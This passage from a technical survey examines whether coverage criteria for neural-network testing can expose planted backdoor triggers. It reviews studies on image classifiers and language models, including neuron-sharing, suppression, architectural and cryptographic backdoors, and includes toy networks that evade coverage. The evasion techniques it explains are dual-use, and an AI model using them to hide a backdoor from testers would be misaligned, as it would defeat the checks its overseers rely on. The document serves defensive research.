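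Guo and colleagues' 2025 review lists one criterion built for transformers, Mask Neuron Coverage, from 2022. For the internal representations of words and the attention weights between them, it divides the range of values seen in training into equal sections and measures the share of sections that the tests reach. A mask leaves out words and connections that seem unimportant. Attention weights describe pairs of tokens, so a trigger made of two ordinary words might produce an unusual weight between them. But if every value falls in a section that the tests have already reached, a new combination of those values doesn't raise the score. The mask could also remove a connection that matters only when the trigger is present.

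Ren and colleagues applied seven existing criteria, including versions of NLC, to five transformers. They had to leave out criteria whose computing time grows too quickly with model size. In October 2026 they concluded that testers urgently need better criteria designed for transformers.

*Less is Enough* (2026) measures coverage as the share of task-relevant features that appear in a set of texts. It finds these features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that translates a language model's activations into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The paper uses the measure to generate varied training data, but a tester could apply it to a test suite. If no test contained a trigger phrase, a feature specific to that phrase would show up as uncovered, provided that the autoencoder had learned the feature and the tester had listed it as task-relevant. The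 tester would probably leave it out, because a planted trigger has nothing to do with the task. And if the trigger were a new combination of familiar features, clean texts could cover every listed feature without containing that combination.

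## Whether higher coverage goes with more faults found

Researchers designed these criteria to find ordinary errors, not hidden triggers. If test suites with higher scores reliably found more errors, the criteria would deserve some trust despite their theoretical weaknesses. Researchers have disagreed since 2019 about whether they do, partly because it is unclear what counts as a fault in a neural network. A fault in a program is a mistake in the code that someone can find and correct, but a network has no equivalent line of code, so most studies count the inputs that it gets wrong. These are usually adversarial examples, which a tester can produce in any quantity.

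### Faulty inputs and merely new ones

DeepGauge provided early evidence for the newer criteria. Ma and colleagues added adversarial images to a test set, and most of their coverage measures rose. In a short paper, *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2019) disputed the apparent implication that a suite with higher coverage contains more faulty inputs. They found adversarial examples throughout the finely divided space these criteria define, while natural images were very sparse in it. They concluded that the faults found in earlier studies more likely came from a deliberate search for adversarial examples than from high coverage.

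To separate these explanations, a tester needs new inputs that don't cause errors. In 2026, Ren and colleagues compared such inputs with error-causing ones on transformers. They took 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly and altered each one in two ways. One version had small changes to characters or words that left the model's answer the same. The other had equally small changes that attack software chose to make the answer wrong. In one example, a model had to judge whether two questions meant the same thing. Changing "How" to "Htow" didn't affect its answer, but changing "medicine" to "medicwne" reversed it.

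Harmless changes raised coverage almost as much as adversarial ones. Taken alone, the adversarial texts seemed to confirm the earlier result. For Llama-2, a 7-billion-parameter language model from Meta, they raised SNAC from 45.1% to as much as 68.0%. The table shows the increases in percentage points, with harmless changes before the slash and adversarial ones after it. Decoder-only models write text one token at a time, encoder-only models read a whole text at once, and encoder-decoder models combine the two.

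| Measure | Decoder-only (such as Llama-2) | Encoder-only (such as BERT) | Encoder-decoder (such as T5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NC, threshold 0.75 | 1.9 / 4.1 | 2.4 / 2.6 | 2.8 / 3.0 |
| KMNC, k = 100 | 3.8 / 4.2 | 2.8 / 2.9 | 4.2 / 4.4 |
| NBC | 21.6 / 22.1 | 19.3 / 19.8 | 20.8 / 19.9 |
| SNAC | 21.8 / 22.6 | 19.4 / 20.1 | 20.6 / 20.9 |
| Causality-aware coverage | 0.1 / 0.6 | 0.7 / 1.0 | 0.5 / 0.6 |

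Ren and colleagues report that adversarial texts raised coverage by an average of 0.32 percentage points more than harmless texts did, excluding NLC and its variant NLC+, which sometimes rose less with adversarial texts. The difference is probably real, since 16 of the 20 remaining comparisons they tested were statistically significant, but it is too small to be very useful. A tester who sees SNAC jump by 20 points can conclude that the new inputs are unusual, but not that the model got any of them wrong. Spelling mistakes would raise SNAC too, so a rise can't be used to single out hidden triggers.

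Ren and colleagues averaged each neuron's activations over all the tokens in a text before measuring coverage, which could also hide a trigger. If a neuron has an activation of 10 for a one-word trigger and 0 for the other 127 tokens, its average is about 0.08, which is easy to miss.

### Using coverage to search for faults

Even if coverage is a poor way to judge a finished test suite, it might help a tester find new faults. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) studied this by adding a term to two standard methods for producing adversarial examples. The term rewards a more even spread of activations within a layer, so that idle neurons switch on and neuron coverage rises.

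They started each suite from 100 images, divided equally among the classes. By varying the attack, the layers it targeted and the weight of the new term, they produced 2,095 suites for eight models. Four classified digits, two classified small colour photographs and two steered a car. Every altered image that a model got wrong counted as a detected defect. For the steering models, they sorted the angles into two-degree intervals to decide which answers were wrong.

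Eight models, two attacks and four neuron coverage (NC) thresholds gave 64 possible correlations between NC and the share of wrong answers. Only 2 were strongly positive, while 33 were negative and 8 had no value. Both strong correlations came from the same digit classifier under the same attack, 0.76 at a threshold of 0.2 and 0.75 at a threshold of 0.5. At a threshold of 0, the correlation for that classifier and attack was −0.67, so testers using different thresholds could have drawn opposite conclusions from the same test suites.

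Higher neuron coverage also tended to make the images less natural, a pattern found in 44 of 64 correlations. In 21 of 64, higher coverage was associated with less balanced predictions, because raising it favoured certain classes.

These results count against NC as a search target but are less informative about NC as a measurement. The new term competes with the attack's original goal. The models got 65% of the altered images wrong on average when the term had zero weight, and only 35% when it had the largest weight. Many other added goals would probably have lowered the error rate too. Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against making NC the objective of test generation, but say they don't claim it is useless. Pei and colleagues had already seen a smaller effect of this kind, when adding the coverage term to their digit search reduced the number of disagreements it found.

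Ren and colleagues used coverage differently and got a better result. They used fuzzing, a method that makes large numbers of altered inputs and checks how a program responds. Starting from 1,000 texts, they substituted synonyms, changed tenses and repeated words until they had 10,000 new ones. Whenever an altered text raised coverage without fooling the model, they queued it for further alteration. They used coverage only to choose which texts to build on, so they did not have to trade it off against finding errors in the same calculation.

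| Guidance | Texts out of 10,000 that fooled the model |
|---|---|
| None | 1,589 |
| NC | 1,604 |
| SNAC | 1,801 |
| NBC | 1,815 |
| All three | 2,045 |

The combination raised the share of adversarial texts by 4.56 percentage points, a relative increase of 29%. The paper's introduction gives the gain as 3.35%, but these counts support the higher figure. NC alone added only 15 texts, which could easily be due to chance.

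Translations and summaries are rarely simply right or wrong, so for these tasks the experiment measured the fall in BLEU, a score for how closely a text matches a reference. Unguided changes lowered BLEU by 7.11%, and coverage-guided changes lowered it by 10.65%. Guidance from all three criteria took about four and a half minutes for classification and just over two hours for the other tasks. This is the best evidence here that coverage can help a tester find faults, though the experiment used coverage to guide a search, not to score a finished test suite.

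### Retraining and robustness

Developers normally correct a network by training it further on the inputs it got wrong. If coverage identifies valuable tests, retraining on tests with higher coverage should produce a better model. In 2020, Yan and colleagues found that it often didn't. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, repeated and extended the Yan group's experiments on four datasets and nine models.

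Both teams used DeepHunter, a tool that uses coverage to guide image changes such as rotation and blurring. They compared it with methods that use gradients to choose the pixel changes most likely to cause an error. Both teams counted each altered image that the model misclassified as a fault. They found more faults with the gradient methods, which is unsurprising because those methods target errors directly.

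Another comparison by Yang and colleagues better isolates the effect of coverage. They divided DeepHunter's tests into those that had raised coverage and those that hadn't, and retrained models on each group. The two sets of models did not differ significantly on measures of quality, most of which concern how a model responds to adversarial examples. If retraining on tests that raise coverage improves a model no more than retraining on tests that don't, coverage is a poor guide to which tests are worth keeping.

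The experiments also give DeepHunter some support. Retraining on images from the gradient methods did not repair the failures DeepHunter had found, and the reverse was also true. Yan and colleagues thought this was because only DeepHunter could rotate and blur images. But when Yang and colleagues restricted DeepHunter to the kind of changes that gradient methods can also make, its failures still survived the retraining. A tester who relies only on the stronger gradient methods can therefore leave some faults in place. It is less clear that coverage guidance helped find those faults, because the same changes without it might have found them too.

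Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, tested whether coverage correlates with robustness, meaning how much an input can change before the model's answer does. They trained 25 image classifiers in the usual way and produced 75 more by retraining these on adversarial examples. For each dataset, they ran the same standard test images through all the models and compared the coverage scores with two measures of robustness, including CLEVER, an estimate of the smallest alteration that could change an answer.

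Neuron coverage (NC) had a weak negative correlation with CLEVER robustness scores, between −0.16 and −0.29. Strong neuron activation coverage (SNAC) had a weak positive one, but only for models that classified colour photographs. Dong and colleagues also added adversarial examples to the test sets and found that larger rises in coverage were not associated with larger gains in robustness after retraining.

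The study is large, with more than 6,100 GPU hours, but it compares many models under one test suite. A tester usually has one model and wants to know which suite is better. The negative correlation might only mean that ordinary images activate fewer neurons in robust models. It does not show that a suite with higher NC would have found fewer faults in any of those models.

### Counting causes instead of wrong answers

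Counting wrong answers can overstate how many faults a test suite finds, because one fault can cause many wrong answers. Suppose a classifier misreads every 7 with a crossbar as a 2. A suite with 40 such images produces more wrong answers than one with a single crossed 7 and five unrelated errors, but the smaller suite reveals more distinct faults.

Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, therefore tried to count the causes of errors. Their method has four steps:

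1. Collect the images that the model misclassifies, from both the training and test data.
2. Run them through VGG-16, a standard image network, and record 512 of its activations as a description of each image. Add the correct label and the model's wrong one.
3. Compress these descriptions and group similar images into clusters, leaving out isolated ones.
4. Count each cluster as one fault.

For a LeNet-5 digit classifier, clustering reduced 1,215 misclassified test images and 8,055 misclassified training images to 85 faults. The clusters only approximate causes, since two images can look alike but be misclassified for different reasons. Aghababaeyan and colleagues tested the approximation by retraining the classifier on 85% of the images in a cluster and checking its accuracy on the rest.

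They then compared test sets of equal size in 30 configurations, combining six model-dataset pairings with five sizes from 100 to 1,000 images. The table includes two versions of surprise coverage and two diversity measures that don't use the tested model.

| Measure | Configurations out of 30 with a significant positive correlation with faults |
|---|---|
| Geometric diversity | 30 |
| Standard deviation of image features | 10 |
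| KMNC | 5 |
| TKNC | 4 |
| Surprise coverage, likelihood version | 3 |
| NC | 2 |
| NBC | 2 |
| SNAC | 2 |
| Surprise coverage, distance version | 0 |

Of 210 correlations between coverage and faults found, 18 were positive and significant. At the usual 5% level, chance alone would produce about five such results, so coverage may contain a little information about faults. But no criterion correlated with faults consistently across models and sizes.

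Geometric diversity did much better. Let V be a table with one row of VGG-16 features for each image. The measure is

G = det(V · Vᵀ),

where Vᵀ is V with its rows and columns exchanged. The determinant, det, is the squared volume of the shape that the rows span. Two images with the features (1, 0) and (0, 1) give G = 1. If the second image is instead (1, 0.1), almost a copy of the first, G falls to 0.01.

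The comparison may favour diversity, because the study uses VGG-16 features both to measure diversity and to define faults. Images that are far apart in those features will tend to fall into more of the clusters that define faults. Aghababaeyan and colleagues report that they tested for a confounding factor and found none, but faults identified without VGG-16 would make a more convincing test. In preliminary experiments they counted wrong answers instead of clusters, and neither diversity nor coverage correlated significantly with that count. Diversity therefore did well only when faults were defined by clusters, while coverage did poorly under both definitions.

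Counting causes makes sense for ordinary testing, but it gives a hidden trigger very little weight. If none of the images contain the trigger, the trigger forms no cluster. Adding a thousand triggered images might produce only one cluster, or a few if the method separates them by true label. A criterion could therefore correlate almost perfectly with the number of faults in a classifier that has 85 and still miss the one that somebody planted.

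### Whether coverage should go with faults at all

Defenders of coverage can reply that all these studies expect too much of it. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, a critique of the paper in which Yuan and colleagues introduced NLC. Yuan and colleagues had compared criteria by assuming that a set of adversarial images should score higher than a standard test set, because it reveals more faults. Kim and colleagues object that coverage and the ability to reveal faults are different things. In ordinary software, a single test that exposes a bug typically covers much less code than a full suite that passes. A set of only adversarial images could likewise find many faults while leaving most of the network's normal behaviour untested.

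Yuan and colleagues had also assumed that slightly altered images are a weak test set if the model still classifies them as before. Kim and colleagues checked this with mutants, copies of a model into which a tool has introduced mistakes that developers typically make. The standard test set caught 44 of 101 mutants, and a set of altered images caught 46. A difference of two mutants doesn't show that the altered images are better, but it casts doubt on the assumption that they must be worse. They may have done as well because the alterations push images closer to the point where the model's answer changes, which makes a small difference between two models visible.

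This defence makes the weak correlations count less against coverage. A criterion might be useful for showing that the tests have reached every part of normal behaviour, even if it ignores adversarial examples. But the defence also removes a reason to rely on a high score. If higher coverage need not mean more faults found, a tester with high coverage and no failures still doesn't know whether the network has faults. The coverage argument needs P3, the premise that exercising an element would reveal the misbehaviour, and Kim and colleagues give no reason to believe it. They still recommend judging criteria by how they respond to test sets that reveal more or fewer faults, provided the faults are real or deliberately introduced and more varied than adversarial examples. They note that no comprehensive collection of real faults in neural networks exists yet.

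There is better reason to think that neuron path coverage measures something important than there is for most criteria. When Xie and colleagues set the neurons on an input's critical path to zero, most predictions changed. This supports their choice of neurons, but it doesn't show that test suites that cover more kinds of path find more faults. Neither Ren and colleagues nor Aghababaeyan and colleagues included the criterion in their comparisons. Ren and colleagues considered it often impractical because the tester has to trace each prediction backwards through the layers.

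Coverage seems to rise with the variety of a test suite. Ren and colleagues compared a set of 5,000 different texts with sets they made by repeatedly altering a small sample of those texts. They expected the original texts to score highest, then a very large set of altered copies, then a smaller one. The scores followed this order in 26 of 33 configurations for classification and 18 of 22 for translation and summarisation. In another experiment, they expected test sets with two classes of text to score higher than sets with only one, and this happened in 30 of 33 configurations.

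Kim and colleagues' critique also applies to the first of these results, because Ren and colleagues took their design from Yuan and colleagues. Noisy copies of 100 images can look repetitive to a person but varied to a network. When Kim and colleagues chose 100 images from different regions of a network's activations, sets of noisy copies had an overall pattern of activations close to that of the full test set. The pattern was much further from the full test set's when all 100 images came from one region. The expected order may therefore be wrong for some samples, which would make coverage look less accurate than it is.

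A developer can use a low coverage score as a sign that the tests are too similar, which is useful in ordinary testing. The score is little help against an attacker, because a varied test suite can still lack the trigger.

### A score that depends on the order of the tests

Kim and colleagues also question whether NLC is a coverage criterion, because adding a test can lower the score. Yuan and colleagues avoid this by counting only increases, but the score then depends on the order of the tests.

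Suppose one neuron has activations of 10, −10, 5 and −5 on four tests. If 10 and −10 come first, their variance is 100. Adding 5 and −5 would lower it to 62.5, so the rule excludes them and the score stays at 100. If 5 and −5 come first, their variance is 25. Adding 10 and −10 raises it to 62.5, so the rule keeps all four and the final score is 62.5.

Kim and colleagues measured the effect of test order by shuffling standard test sets 20 times for each of three image classifiers. For small colour photographs, the lowest score was between 0.84% and 4.22% below the highest, depending on the model. For ImageNet, a dataset of larger photographs, the gap was between 7.46% and 10.42%, so a 5% difference in score between two ImageNet suites could come from test order alone. Order doesn't affect criteria that count discrete obligations, such as NC and KMNC, because an obligation stays met once a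 test has met it.

NLC also sums the scores of all layers, although activations can be much larger in some layers than in others. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, the last layer always contributed more than 89% of the total. If a trigger produced an unusual combination of activations in an early layer, the total might hardly change. Reporting each layer separately, as Kim and colleagues suggest, would at least show the change in that layer's score.

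### Common faults and chosen ones

Most of the faults in these studies are easy to find, whereas hidden triggers are designed to be rare. Both digit classifiers that Aghababaeyan and colleagues tested got many ordinary test images wrong, about 12% for one and 16% for the other, so a random suite of 100 images would typically contain a dozen errors or more. Ren and colleagues' unguided changes fooled a model about 16% of the time. When faults are this common, almost any suite finds some, so coverage can add little.

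Coverage could therefore predict common faults poorly and still help find a rare one, as code coverage helps find a planted branch. This is harder in a network, which has many harmless coverage gaps. The weak correlations are a reason to have less confidence in coverage, but they do not settle whether it can reveal a trigger.

The gain from fuzzing might help little in finding a trigger. If a random change to an input produces the trigger once in a million attempts, 10,000 attempts have about a 1% chance of producing it. If guidance improves the odds by 29%, as it did for Ren and colleagues' adversarial texts, the chance rises to about 1.3%.

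Guidance could do much better if parts of the trigger also raised coverage. The invented neuron D switches on only when all 20 parts of a trigger are present. If ordinary inputs never activate the neurons for the separate parts, an input with one part covers a new neuron, so the search keeps it. Adding a second part covers another, and the search could assemble the whole trigger one part at a time. If ordinary inputs already activate each part's neuron separately, combining some of the parts does not raise NC, and the search must again guess the whole trigger.

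Sensitivity to adversarial examples may be undesirable in a search for triggers, because it would raise an alarm for honestly trained networks too. For a fairer test, a tester could adapt the comparison that Ren and colleagues made with spelling mistakes, adding triggered inputs to one copy of a test suite and equally unusual harmless inputs to another, then checking whether coverage rose more in the first.

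## Where a trigger sits in a network

Triggered inputs can raise coverage more than equally unusual harmless inputs only if they exercise something in the network that the harmless ones don't. Premise P2 of the coverage argument is that a trigger response needs an element that clean inputs leave unexercised. If P2 is false, a tester can exercise every element with clean inputs and still know nothing about the trigger.

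### Neurons that stay idle on clean inputs

Early evidence supported P2. Gu and colleagues noticed that their triggered images activated neurons that were idle on clean images. In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) found such neurons in two more networks. One recognised faces and was triggered by a particular pair of sunglasses. The other recognised spoken digits and was triggered by a noise pattern.

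Liu and colleagues deleted the neurons that clean inputs hardly activated and found that the triggers depended on them. They ran clean inputs through each network and ranked the filters in its last convolutional layer by average activation, counting each filter as one neuron. They then removed neurons one by one, starting with the least active, until accuracy on clean inputs had dropped by about 4%. The attack success rate fell from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for spoken digits, and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs with a Post-it as the trigger.

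A list of neurons that clean inputs don't activate is essentially a neuron coverage report, but it would have been hard to use as evidence of tampering. The attack success rate dropped sharply only after 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons had been removed, and the first neurons removed had responded to neither clean nor triggered inputs. A tester would therefore have found the trigger's neurons among many harmless idle ones. Networks without triggers have idle neurons too. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work that removed a significant fraction of a network's neurons to save computing time, without hurting its accuracy.

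### Neurons that do both jobs

Liu and colleagues then tried, as attackers, to make P2 false. They controlled the training so that the same small set of neurons produced both the normal behaviour and the trigger response. In the speech and traffic-sign networks, 3% to 15% of the last convolutional layer's neurons handled both. In the face network, about 84% of the layer was inactive whether or not the sunglasses were present. With no defence in place, the attacks worked about as well as before, except that the success rate for traffic signs fell from 99% to 90%.

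Deleting idle neurons no longer helped. In the face network, the trigger kept working until accuracy on clean faces had fallen below 23%. In the speech network, lowering the attack success rate to 13% now reduced clean accuracy by 55% instead of 4%.

Liu and colleagues suggest two ways a network can respond to a trigger without neurons dedicated to it. The trigger can suppress neurons that clean inputs activate, or the response can depend on how strongly neurons activate rather than on which ones do. Neuron coverage (NC) can miss both, because clean inputs may already have covered the neurons involved.

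They also trained the networks further on clean data. In theory, this should damage a trigger that shares neurons with normal behaviour but not one that uses idle neurons, because gradient descent doesn't change the weights of a neuron that no training input activates. The traffic-sign results fit this theory. After clean training, the attack success rate was 92% for the original trigger and 42% for the one that shared neurons. The speech results don't fit, since the success rate fell to 44% for the original trigger and only to 52% for the one that shared neurons. For faces, both rates fell to zero. Whether a trigger survives retraining evidently depends on more than where it sits.

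Deleting idle neurons has also proved unreliable against attackers who weren't trying to evade it. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (Xu and Koffas, 2025) examined 12 published attacks on image classifiers. The paper measured how much the output of each of 512 neurons changed, on average, when the trigger was added to a clean image. In the poisoned networks, some neurons changed far more than any did in a clean network. *CatchBackdoor* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) similarly attributes trigger responses to a "trojan path" of especially influential neurons.

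But a prominent neuron isn't necessarily idle on clean inputs. If the trigger makes a neuron's activation fall from 5 to 0, the change is large, yet clean inputs regularly activate that neuron. When Xu and Koffas applied Fine-Pruning, which deletes idle neurons and then retrains on clean data, five of the 12 attacks fell below a 20% success rate and the other seven stayed above 70%. Another method, which prunes neurons that set off the backdoor when their weights are disturbed, brought 11 of the 12 below 50%. The most likely explanation is that most of these triggers relied on a few identifiable neurons, and that in many cases clean inputs used those neurons too. Fine-Pruning may also have stopped deleting neurons before it reached them.

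Xu and Koffas showed that an attacker who controls training can spread the network's response to a trigger so widely that no neuron stands out. The attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time after Fine-Pruning.

### Triggers in language models

Some backdoors in language models depend on very few neurons. *SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) planted three kinds of backdoor in two models with 8 billion parameters, then searched for the smallest set of neurons whose removal would disable each one. One backdoor made Llama 3.1 refuse every request that contained a trigger phrase. Removing 0.42% of the neurons cut the attack success rate from 100% to 0% on the kind of text used in training and to 0.4% on other text, while a general knowledge score fell only from 68.8% to 67.2%. A backdoor triggered by a poetic style was harder to remove. After 0.14% of the neurons were removed, it still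 worked on 15% of texts like those used in training and 30% of others.

These results show that the response needed certain neurons and that normal behaviour mostly didn't. P2 requires that clean inputs leave an element unexercised, which is slightly different. A neuron can be active on clean text, and so count as covered, even if removing it does little harm. Yu and colleagues also searched with triggered texts, which a tester looking for an unknown trigger doesn't have.

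At the extreme, fewer than ten neurons can carry a backdoor in a language model, as Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) found in *Lazare, veni foras*. These neurons are nearly inactive on ordinary inputs. An automated audit of the weights, with no clean model for comparison, flagged 91.4% of the altered models and 9.7% of the unaltered ones. If one model in a hundred were altered, about nine in ten flagged models would be unaltered.

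Other backdoors involve many components. Besides neurons, transformers have attention heads, which move information between words. In *Backdoor Collapse* (2025), disabling a single head in one of the most important layers lowered the attack success rate by 38% to 60%. If several heads each have an effect that large, the backdoor response probably depends on them in combination. The heads may also process ordinary text. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes heads in poisoned models that concentrate on the trigger when it is present but behave normally on clean text.

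The most detailed evidence comes from Gaperon, a family of English-French language models whose developers deliberately included harmless triggers in the pretraining data. One trigger, three Latin words, makes the model continue an English text in French. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, traced it through the 8-billion-parameter version by a method called activation patching:

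1. Run a prompt with the trigger and save the activations.
2. Run it again with noise in place of the trigger, so that the model continues in English.
3. Repeat the second run, but replace the activations of one component with those saved from the first.
4. Measure how much of the model's preference for French returns.

No attention head restored more than about 3%, and the ten most important heads together restored only 20% to 25%. These heads, in the early layers, combined the trigger's words into one signal. The signal then passed through the middle layers in a form that a classifier trained to recognise French couldn't detect. The neurons of the last layer turned the signal into French words and accounted for about 63% of the effect.

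In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) compared the ten heads that mattered most for a trigger with the ten that mattered most for ordinary French or German. The two lists shared three to six heads, which gives a Jaccard index (the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one) of 0.18 to 0.43. Two random lists would have an index below 0.01. Lasnier and colleagues conclude that these triggers take over existing language components instead of forming their own circuits, and that a search for abnormal activations may therefore miss them.

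This could be peculiar to triggers that call on something the model does anyway, but a refusal backdoor does that too. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) estimates the direction, or particular combination of many neurons, in which a trigger shifts a model's activations. When the planted behaviour was refusal, this direction overlapped strongly with those for ordinary refusals, by 0.73 in one model. The method of planting a backdoor may also matter. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned finished models on 1,000 examples, a tenth of them poisoned, while the Gaperon triggers were in the training data from the start. None of these experiments varies the method while keeping the behaviour the same.

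But P2 doesn't require the whole response to be separate. The model has to recognise the trigger before it can switch to French, and P2 is true if even one element is used only for that recognition. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, looked for such elements among the features that sparse autoencoders find in a model's activations. They compared prompts containing the trigger with ordinary translation requests and random training text, and found some features that were active on almost all the triggered prompts and almost none of the others. P2 therefore seems to be true for these triggers if we count features, rather than neurons, as the elements.

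The same experiment counts against P3, the premise that exercising the element would reveal the misbehaviour. Switching on many of the features that reliably detected the trigger rarely made the model write French, and switching them off rarely stopped it. Features of the residual stream, the running total that each layer adds to, had much more control over the response. In the best case, removing a selected set of them lowered the share of French continuations by 79 percentage points. A tester who activated a feature that only detects the trigger, without using the trigger itself, might see nothing wrong.

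Antoun and colleagues also knew the trigger. They selected features by their response to it, and for their best detectors they trained the autoencoder on data in which about 1% of the examples contained the trigger.

### One trigger in two small networks

Two invented networks show how much depends on the way a response is built. Each receives two on-off signals, *a* and *b*, and a number *c* between 0 and 1. In clean inputs, exactly one signal is on, so a + b = 1. For these inputs, the correct class is A if *c* is above 0.5 and B otherwise. The trigger switches both signals off, which forces class B. Each network chooses A if its output is above zero.

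Network 1 has two hidden neurons, ReLU(c) and k = ReLU(1 − a − b), and computes

output = ReLU(c) − 2k − 0.5.

Network 2 has only one hidden neuron, h = ReLU(c + 2(a + b − 1)), and computes

output = h − 0.5.

The table gives their activations on four clean tests and one triggered input.

| a, b, c | Right class | Network 1: ReLU(c), k | Output | Network 2: h | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0.1 | B | 0.1, 0 | −0.4 (B) | 0.1 | −0.4 (B) |
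| 0, 1, 0.3 | B | 0.3, 0 | −0.2 (B) | 0.3 | −0.2 (B) |
| 1, 0, 0.6 | A | 0.6, 0 | 0.1 (A) | 0.6 | 0.1 (A) |
| 0, 1, 0.9 | A | 0.9, 0 | 0.4 (A) | 0.9 | 0.4 (A) |
| 0, 0, 0.9 (trigger) | A | 0.9, 1 | −1.6 (B) | 0 | −0.5 (B) |

The networks agree on every input, clean or triggered. In network 1, *k* is zero whenever exactly one signal is on, so it serves only the trigger. In network 2, the trigger pushes the sum below zero and switches off the neuron that handles clean inputs. Liu and colleagues described this kind of suppression.

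Their coverage scores are very different. The profile in this table comes from poisoned training data for k-multisection coverage (KMNC) and from clean data for strong activation coverage (SNAC), because these choices give each criterion the best chance of revealing the trigger.

| Score | Network 1, clean tests | With the trigger added | Network 2, clean tests | With the trigger added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
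| NC, threshold 0 | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| KMNC, four slices per neuron | 63% | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| SNAC | 0% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

The coverage argument works for network 1, because the clean tests leave *k* uncovered and an engineer who asks what *k* is for will find the trigger. For network 2, the clean tests give full NC and KMNC. The triggered input changes none of the scores, because it sets *h* to 0, as does a clean input with *c* = 0. Both inputs produce the same values from the hidden neuron onwards, so no criterion based only on hidden activations and outputs can distinguish the triggered input from an ordinary member of class B.

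Since the behaviour is the same, the difference in scores must come from the construction, as it did in the avionics software that Gay and colleagues examined.

Network 2 leaves other clues. An input with both signals on is neither clean nor the trigger, but it makes *h* at least 2, and the network always outputs A. A tester who insisted on meeting the SNAC obligation for *h* would have to use such an input, and with *c* at 0.1 would find an error, though not the planted one. In practice, nobody investigates every such obligation, since almost all the neurons in Usman and colleagues' LeNet-5 had one.

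Recording the sum before ReLU would also help. The sum is 0.9 − 2 = −1.1 for the triggered input in the table, and it never falls below zero for clean inputs. But an attacker could replace the 2 in the formula for *h* with 0.5. The sum would then be 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 and the output −0.1, which is still class B. An ordinary input with *c* = 0.4 gives the same sum and output.

### What pairs of neurons add

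Sign-sign coverage, the neural version of MC/DC, does reveal a gap in network 2. If *a* and *b* count as on at 1 and off at 0, one obligation requires two tests between which *a* changes, *b* stays the same and *h* switches on or off. No two clean inputs can meet it, because in clean inputs *b* always changes when *a* does.

Suppose the tester constructs inputs to fill the gap. If *b* stays on, the sum for *h* is never negative, so *h* can't switch off. If *b* stays off, turning off *a* lowers the sum from *c* to *c* − 2, and *h* switches off. The tester can therefore meet the obligation only by using the trigger. If *c* is 0.9 in that test, the answer changes from A to B and the tester discovers the backdoor.

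With *c* at 0.3, the tester would notice nothing, because B is the right answer anyway. In the version with 0.5 instead of 2, the sum becomes negative only if *c* is below 0.5, so every triggered test that meets the obligation gives a correct answer. The tester then covers the pair fully, with the trigger in the test suite, and sees no error.

The coverage gap is also a poor warning sign. Network 2 has three sign-sign obligations, one for each input, and clean tests meet none of them. The one for *c* is impossible to meet because *c* is never negative. A network without a trigger, whose hidden neuron is ReLU(c) and ignores *a* and *b*, has the same three obligations. Clean tests meet none of those either, so the two coverage reports are identical. The networks can be told apart only when someone tries to meet the obligations and finds that none can be met in the network without a trigger.

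A person can do that for three obligations, but a real network has too many. Suppose 50 pixels at the edge of an image are dark in every clean image and the first layer has 100 neurons. That alone gives 5,000 obligations that no pair of clean images can meet. In Usman and colleagues' measurements, almost all sign-sign obligations went unmet even for the small LeNet-1.

Software could work through thousands of test obligations, constructing a pair of inputs for each and checking whether the network's answer changes when it shouldn't. But when Sun and colleagues did this, they found many ordinary adversarial examples in networks without a trigger. If the search also found a planted trigger, the tester would need some way to tell it apart from those examples.

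### Extra branches in the architecture

*Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022) introduced backdoors built into a network's architecture. The simplest kind is an extra branch that outputs zero until the trigger appears, and it is the best case for P2. Network 1 would be an example if *k* were a separate branch.

Neuron coverage could reveal a branch that contains a trigger, but reading the architecture is more direct. A network may have millions of neurons but only dozens or hundreds of layers, and its designers chose each layer and connection for a reason. An engineer can therefore ask what a branch is for, as they would with an unexplained line of code.

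People still overlook these branches. Childress and colleagues cite a study by Langford and others in which only 37% of professional reviewers noticed a branch the researchers inserted. Modern architectures contain many legitimate side connections, and some come from automated searches rather than being designed by hand.

Scanning software is faster, but it is unclear how often its warnings are right. One scanner checked 4.47 million versions of publicly shared models and reported about 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models. It labelled some of these issues architectural backdoors. Childress and colleagues treat those as suspicious rather than confirmed because, they say, no public analysis has shown that anyone can trigger them.

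An attacker can also make the extra branch harder to recognize by having it share neurons with the normal path, or by dividing its logic among several layers so that no part looks malicious alone. A compromised compiler can add the branch after the review, when it translates the network for a particular chip, so reviewers would have to inspect the version that runs.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

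Backdoors at the opposite extreme leave no usable trace anywhere in the network. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that these exist for two simple kinds of network, if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. They also prove a weaker result that applies to any classifier.

The weaker result is that nobody without the secret key can make the hidden signature check in the bank's classifier accept an input, even with a full description of the classifier. This result assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The signature check is still a separate part of the network, so P2 is true. The check runs on every input, but the neuron that turns on for a valid signature stays off in every test the tester can construct, so P1 can never be achieved. The gap in coverage remains visible, and someone who reads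 the network's structure might recognise the check.

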